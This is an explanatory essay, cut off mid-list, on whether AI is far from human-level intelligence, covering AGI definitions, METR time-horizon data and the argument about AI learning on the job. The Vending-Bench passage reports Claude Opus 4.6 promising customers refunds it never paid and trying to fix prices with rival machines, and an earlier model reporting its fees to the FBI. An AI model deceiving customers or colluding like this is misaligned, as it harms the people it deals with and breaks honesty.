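# Is AI still far from human-level intelligence? The skeptical arguments and how they have held up

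## What "human-level" means and how the skeptical argument is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do what a capable person can do. There is no agreed test for when a system reaches this human-level threshold, and people in the field disagree about how far off it is, though few deny that AI is improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

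Skeptics accept that AI is improving but deny that more of the same improvement will produce a system able to take over complex human work. They usually give specific reasons, such as that AI loses focus on long tasks, fails to learn from experience, or follows routines drilled into it during training. These claims can be tested only once it is clear where the threshold for human-level intelligence lies and what each claim is supposed to prove.

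### How the systems work

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word that could come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. In training, a program runs the network over an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training adjusts it toward the ones that score well. The score is often a verifiable reward,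 meaning one that a program can compute, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it picks up while in use has to fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When the window fills up on a long job, the usual remedy has been compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that each round of compaction can lose details, such as why a fix failed. A newer remedy lets the model keep written notes and search its earlier windows.

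An agent is a model that takes many steps toward a goal by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software around it, called a harness, sends the model's actions to the tools, returns the results, and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

### Four definitions and a weaker one

One way to define human-level AI is to compare machines with people task by task. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since AI already beats people at many things, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at much of what it does. They also note that the human standard changes as better tools and schooling let people do more, so they define it by what individuals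 can do today. The definition doesn't specify which tasks count. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, an earlier DeepMind proposal for grading systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" also didn't specify the tasks or how many of them make a system general.

Employers would probably prefer a different test, which is whether the system can replace a remote worker, someone who does a whole job through a computer. The idea is old. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces an "employment test" to Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, who wanted machines to qualify by doing the jobs that people are paid to do. OpenAI's charter uses a similar standard when it refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A worker also has to notice what needs doing and remember what went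 wrong last month, so a system could outperform people on most individual tasks and still be a poor hire.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test", reported in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. That sets the level at the best human minds, far above the median. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also requires breadth but sets the level lower, at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. Under either definition, a system that lacks one of the required abilities fails, even if it excels at all the others.

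The remaining definition is based on how a system learns, rather than what it already knows. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, counts a system as AGI if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This idea goes back to the researcher François Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has proposed a lower threshold called "Minimal AGI", which an agent reaches when it can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that can also produce scientific theories and symphonies. His test for Minimal AGI is stricter than the name suggests. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, the system must pass a suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without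 finding a weak point.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI has existed for several years. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman within a narrow domain, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

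### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman said he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and that he did not mention this benchmark in September. The benchmark was modest, because Huang had in mind an app that went viral briefly. R&D World quotes him putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

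The best case for Astra is how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score of 99.9% in a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. At maximum effort in that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

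Astra passes for human-level on the main test of how efficiently a system learns something new, but on the evidence of its launch it does not meet the remote-worker definition. OpenAI reported that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't show how far Astra is from human performance, but an employer could hardly hand a whole job to a system with these scores.

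It also did not satisfy those who want the full range of human abilities. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He added that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the well-educated-adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example, however, was an older model, GPT-5.6, which he supervised for three hours while it moved his playlists to Spotify. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI. Its definition covers *any* human skill, and its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which the outside world lacks.

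Almost everyone in this quarrel accepted what Astra had done but disagreed about which accomplishments count toward AGI, and some of them have a financial stake in the answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but said the term still matters to a company that needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds.

### The argument in four steps

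Most skeptical arguments have the same skeleton, whatever ability they are about. Call the ability X.

1. Human-level work needs X.
2. Current AI lacks X.
3. Incremental progress, meaning more computing power, more data and refinements of present methods, will not supply X.
4. Supplying X in some other way will take long.

If all four steps hold, human-level AI is a long way off. Steps 1 and 2 alone establish only that AI has not reached human level today, which is compatible with its doing so next year. Step 3 adds that somebody has to invent something first. The claim that human-level AI is far off depends on step 4, which usually gets the least argument. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made claims from both the start and the end of this argument in October 2025, when he said that the models "are not there" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, that AGI was at least a decade away. A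 list of AI failures supports the first statement but gives almost no support to the second.

Different evidence would refute each step. A system that did the work to a human standard using a substitute for X would refute the claim that the work needs X. In the case of memory, many people assume that a machine colleague must learn as people do, with lasting changes inside it, which for a language model would mean changes to its weights. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls that question a detail and says that letting models write things down in a scratchpad has gone "unreasonably far". Whether notes are a full substitute for changes to the weights is an empirical question. If they are, it doesn't matter that the weights stay fixed.

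A direct test with a human baseline can refute the claim that current AI lacks a particular ability. This has happened publicly at least once. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize guessed that the number of actions needed to solve a game would continue to separate people from AI, since an AI might succeed only after much more trial and error. Astra's results refuted that guess.

Step 3 is harder to test because it depends on what counts as incremental. The obvious way to refute it would be to find X in a model built by enlarging or refining the previous one. But it can be unclear whether a model fits that description. OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which could sustain long chains of reasoning, was still a language model but also depended on a new way of training. A skeptic can call it a breakthrough that scaling did not produce, while an optimist can call it one more refinement. A skeptic who wants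 step 3 to be refutable therefore has to say in advance which changes would count as a new method.

A new method that arrives quickly would be evidence against step 4, as would a record of such methods appearing every year or two. Even on the skeptics' own description of it, o1 is evidence against this step, since it came out about a year and a half after GPT-4.

Refuting one step does not refute the other three. If a new model turns out to have X, step 2 is false and the argument about X fails. But the skeptic may still have been right that the work needs X, and can make the same four-step argument about another missing ability. If step 4 fails because researchers find the new method within months, scaling would still not have been enough. Optimists tend to overlook this when they treat one beaten benchmark as a refutation of the whole skeptical case. Skeptics tend to answer challenges to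 step 3 with new examples of step 2.

### Speed and distance

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, goes through all four steps and, unusually, concedes from the start that AI is improving quickly. It responds to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggests AGI by 2026 or 2027. The essay compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, arguing that when AGI arrives depends on how far AI still has to go as well as how fast it is improving.

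The evidence for a wide ocean is that people test AI on a narrow selection of tasks. These tasks come neatly packaged, with little background to absorb and a clear right answer, and they are also the easiest to train on. People don't test models on running a class of third-graders or troubleshooting an underperforming team, because models are not yet in a position to try. The essay imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems about to sweep the Games, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or had a teammate. On this view, scaling might not produce abilities such as long-term memory, and people will discover other gaps only when better models run into them.

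A reader fairly objects in a comment under the essay that several of its examples show a lack of access rather than of intelligence. A model given the team's email and chat history might troubleshoot quite well. This weakens the list of examples, but we still can't infer anything from a task that AI hasn't tried. Since we don't know how far AI is from human-level intelligence, the distance could be shorter or longer than we think, and the essay presents its case as suggestive, not as proof.

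The speed of progress, by contrast, can be measured, at least for the inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". At that rate, an ability that needs a thousand times today's effective compute is three years away, and one that needs ten billion times is ten years away. The calculation gives no date if, as step 3 asserts, no amount of compute would produce the ability with present methods. Genewein and colleagues also allow that tenfold growth in the input could mean anything from linear to exponential growth in what the systems can do. Todd's finding that progress has outrun nearly every forecast is therefore strong evidence about the speed of progress, but it is evidence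 about the remaining distance to human-level intelligence only to the extent that the forecasters had named milestones along the way.

### The goalpost dispute

Landmarks tend to lose their importance once AI reaches them. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge exchanging text with it could not tell it from a person. Chess was another proxy for thinking until a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in *Scientific American*, recalls that GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) object to this on methodological grounds in *Does AI already have human-level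 intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* arguing that it does. They write that hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" amount to dogma.

Skeptics reply that the early tests were poor proxies and that dropping a poor proxy is ordinary science. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that chatbots passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that a person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things the exam doesn't test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. Such exams were valid for people because a passing score usually came with those other abilities, and nobody had checked whether the same was true of machines.

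This is a good reply, and the chess case supports it, since the program that beat Kasparov could do little else. But it works only for the tests, not for every excuse. The same article, from February 2026, discounted AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of known techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. By September, Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186. The best earlier bound was 240, and number theorists had worked hard on the question for over a decade.

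Marcus, the cognitive scientist and AI critic who co-wrote that article, has in turn accused Legg of moving the goalposts by redefining AGI as better-than-typical performance on tasks that people typically do. Mitchell describes an older shift toward an easier standard. Early definitions included physical skills, as in the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. When robots kept struggling to handle objects, the common definitions narrowed to what a person can do at a computer.

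A change of test is easier to trust when someone announces it before the result. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, which counts in its favor. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, went further by listing ten tasks and betting money on whether AI will manage eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. But their list mixes criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans, and it includes an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The consultancy prefers its own criteria from August 2025, which it says Astra meets, though it admits that what the model learns "dies with the run".

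## The claim that AI cannot stay on a long task

A common complaint about AI agents is that they do short tasks well but go wrong on long ones. An agent may fix a small bug in a minute, but over several hours it repeats work, drops a requirement, or keeps building on an early mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this pattern in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR found that agents seemed to struggle more with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" than with any single step. Models at the time almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely completed tasks that took more than about four hours.

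Few people would dispute that complex work requires keeping at a goal for days or weeks. The skeptical argument therefore depends on whether AI still can't do this, and on whether the weakness comes from the way language models work, in which case better language models would still have it.

### Why long tasks might go wrong

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If an agent misreads a file format in its third step, every later step that relies on the format is wrong too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, turned this into a general argument against language models in 2023 lectures. He argued that if every step has some chance of an error that takes the answer off course, the chance of staying on course shrinks exponentially with the answer's length.

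Other explanations concern memory. On a long job, the context window fills with old error messages, abandoned plans and files that no longer matter, and the model has to pick out the few lines relevant to the next step. Compaction makes room by replacing earlier context with a summary, but an agent may then repeat a failed fix because the summary left out why it failed. Better notes or a larger window would help with both problems, but would do little about mistakes that have other causes.

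*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the causes of failure on long tasks. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn still fell over time. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, without changing its length, the models made more mistakes. The length of the context therefore explained only part of the decline. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering were much less prone to it.

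### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The simplest version of the argument assumes that a task has n steps, that each independently succeeds with probability p, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right would finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate when that rate is small.

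| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a gain of less than one percentage point, and people cite gains that small as evidence that progress is slowing. On a 100-step task, the same improvement turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The formula describes a real difficulty, but it limits the length of tasks only if something stops the error rate from falling. LeCun's argument depends on that premise, which the formula doesn't establish.

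The formula also leaves out recovery from errors. People finish long projects despite making mistakes because they catch most of them. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but detects and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave unrepaired errors, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Recovery takes extra steps and requires some sign that something is wrong. A coding agent gets that sign when a test fails, but an agent drafting a business strategy may not get one.

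The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, mistakes in the record made further mistakes more likely, so the chance of finishing falls faster than pⁿ. Only measurement can show how these effects balance out on real tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for two hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

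METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it lacked usable measurements.

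METR then runs each AI on each task six times, and software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Next it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Doubling the task's length lowers it by β, so β describes how steeply the AI's success falls off, while α reflects how capable the AI is overall. Plotted against task length, the success rate forms an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks toward zero for very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

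METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. The prototypical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that forgot its earlier attempts would do badly on such a task, so the time horizon is a reasonable test of the skeptical claim.

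### The record from 2019 to November 2026

The longest measured horizon has grown from seconds to days.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
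| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision. The increase from two seconds to 40 hours is a factor of 72,000, or about 16 doublings in seven and a half years.

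The pace has not been constant. METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision left that long-run figure unchanged but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Part of the reason is that METR changed the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and amending 53, for a total of 228. Older models scored lower on the new set, with two versions of GPT-4 losing 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

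*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 analysis of the revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the labs' computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast.

METR's next update, on November 20, 2026, showed no slowdown yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a larger set of tests. The new tests included more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent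 models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is again tenfold growth a year, which in the pⁿ formula would require the rate of unrepaired errors to fall by 90% every year.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed in 2025 that METR's data looked a lot like radioactive decay. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate has a half-life, which is the 50% horizon. This is the pⁿ argument again, with minutes in place of steps. It can be tested, because it implies that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, for every model.

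METR's original report gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) recorded at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. If the failure rate were constant, as the half-life idea assumes, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. The curve through GPT-5's two points also implies about 36% success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the half-life idea suggests, and more reliable on long ones.

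This counts against the idea of drift. If agents became more likely to fail the longer they worked, success would fall faster than under a constant failure rate, and the ratio would be above 0.32. The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.07. METR soon corrected a fitting error, which lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours, and the error bars are so wide that the exact ratio means little.

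A more likely reason for the low ratios is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips at a constant rate caused the failures, all six runs of a task would have the same result for fewer than one in ten tasks of this length, not two in three. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, across 26 AIs, every run had the same result in 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

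So an agent that fails a long task has usually met a particular obstacle that it cannot get past, and would fail there again. Length still matters because a longer task tends to contain more obstacles, and averaged over many tasks, this can look like compounding error. But the remedy is different, because letting the same agent try again helps with random errors but not with a missing skill, which calls for a better model. This doesn't rule out drift, since mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve, which could hide some loss of focus within each task.

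### How far to trust the numbers

The most thorough statistical criticism came in October 2026 from Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. The relationship was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes.

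Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had made predictions for every family. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

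The criticism therefore affects earlier results more than current ones. A leap from 4 minutes to 15 was a smaller achievement than it looked, and some of the excitement about it was misplaced. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each AI's general ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart seems to track ability well, even where its values don't correspond well to minutes of human work.

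The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the timed workers were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. An error that multiplies all the times by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, as it would if METR had put its best people on the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and asked METR for the data. Such a bias would make the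 long tasks look too short, so the true growth would be faster than reported.

The weakest point is the shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, pointed out that METR had very few tasks lasting two to four hours, many of them cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its score by training on such contests, and a company that avoided them for safety reasons would look worse than it was. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

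When a model solves nearly every task in the set, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) declined to take the central figure of 12 hours literally, even though she works at METR. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

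The larger task set from November reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. Having four people attempt a single one-week task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, so as tasks get longer, it becomes harder to avoid estimating human times instead of measuring them. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows whether the nearly straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond about 30 hours, the upper end of the older set. The line could flatten again, in which case a very large jump in the horizon would mean little, or it could steepen, in which case there would be real progress even if the horizon stayed the same. The estimate of "about a work week" is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

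### Agents left to run a business

METR's tasks end when the work is done. An agent with an open-ended job faces a different difficulty, since it gets no signal when it has gone wrong and has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates such a job. The agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each of these actions is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is far more than fits in a context window, so the agent gets a notepad and a searchable store for whatever it needs to keep.

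The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the job made $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model failed badly in some runs. A typical failure began with a small mistake, when the agent assumed an order had arrived. It then tried to stock the machine with goods that were still on their way and misunderstood why that didn't work. In one run, Sonnet went on to declare the business closed and, when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

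These runs come close to the skeptics' description. The agent had the skills and did well most of the time, but after one misreading it went further and further astray without recovering. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when the context window filled up and when a run broke down, so the experiment did not support the idea that memory limits caused the failures. Failure to recover from a mistake fits the evidence better, and the planted-error experiment would also lead one to expect it.

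Later models have mostly stopped collapsing in this way. In November 2025 Andon Labs made a harder version of the test, with a full simulated year and suppliers who try to cheat. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended that year with an average of about $8,000, up from about $5,000 for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so the model stayed coherent for the year without running the business especially well. Opus 4.6 also drew a new kind of complaint. It had been told to maximize its balance, and in pursuing that goal it promised customers refunds that it did not pay and, in a version with competing machines, tried to fix prices with its rivals.

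### What remains of the claim

The claim that AI cannot stay on a long task was fair in early 2025 but is now false for a large class of work. Agents complete software, machine-learning and security tasks that take skilled people days, and many of those tasks require the agent to keep track of what it has already tried. The explanation that blames the nature of language models has also held up poorly. Models of the same broad kind went from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take days as developers improved their training, taught them to reason before answering and gave them better ways to keep notes. A skeptic can count some of these changes as new methods, but they came quickly, and LeCun's formula would also apply to the new systems, since they still write their output piece by piece.

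The claim still holds if it means that AI cannot complete long tasks reliably. The headline figures are for tasks on which the agent fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. If the failure rate were constant over the course of a task, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. The low ratios measured for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 suggest that the true 99% horizon is even shorter. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

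How much this supports the view that human-level AI is far away depends on whether the horizons at different levels of reliability grow at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability and expects the same at higher levels. If so, unreliability only delays when AI can handle tasks of a given length. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 0.18 times its 50% horizon, so with a doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does. If the ratio keeps shrinking, as uncertain figures for Opus 4.6 suggest it might, the delay gets longer and the 50% horizon becomes a worse guide to what one can safely leave to an agent.

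The evidence also covers only some kinds of long task. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons at any given time. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In the November update, models still did worse than people on tasks that require judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that horizons in real research work are far shorter than those on METR's tests.

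METR's comparison is also limited by its human standard, a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. It uses this standard because the tasks have to be self-contained to be fair to both humans and AI. Someone who has worked on the same code for a year would finish many of them sooner. A 40-hour horizon therefore means 40 hours of a newcomer's work, but human workers become more familiar with a project the longer they work on it.

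## The claim that AI does not learn from experience on the job

A new employee becomes experienced within a few weeks or months. Skeptics say that an AI never does, because a model that has done the same task a hundred times begins the next one with the abilities it had at the first. In their view, it lacks continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training. The best-known statement of this claim comes from someone who otherwise expects a great deal of AI.

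### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had probably spent over a hundred hours by June 2025 trying to build tools to help produce it out of language models. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes using the models to make transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that begin and end in text and so ought to suit a language model.

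The lack of improvement bothered Patel more than the rating itself. He could keep changing the prompt, but he couldn't tell a model in general terms what was wrong and have it do better the next week. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model further on a particular job, but someone has to build practice tasks and scoring for each part of the job, which nobody had to do for the editors. Patel granted that a smarter model might turn a remark from its boss into practice problems for itself, but he thought this would be hard to achieve and didn't know whether it would work for every kind of feedback.

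He uses the saxophone to explain why better instructions would not solve the problem. A child learns to play by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong. The next student would read the notes, try to play Charlie Parker and fail too, so the teacher would improve the notes. No child would ever learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

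The comparison somewhat understates what text can teach, since playing the saxophone is a physical skill and editing a transcript is not. Patel's experience also shows that the models learned something. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. The model lost its grasp of his style when the session ended, though, and summaries of earlier work didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

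Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him on the podcast that models would automate such work within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could easily collect the data. Patel was more excited than most optimists about AI in the long run, because copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

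He attached dates to two outcomes on which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, AI does the taxes of his small business from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices.
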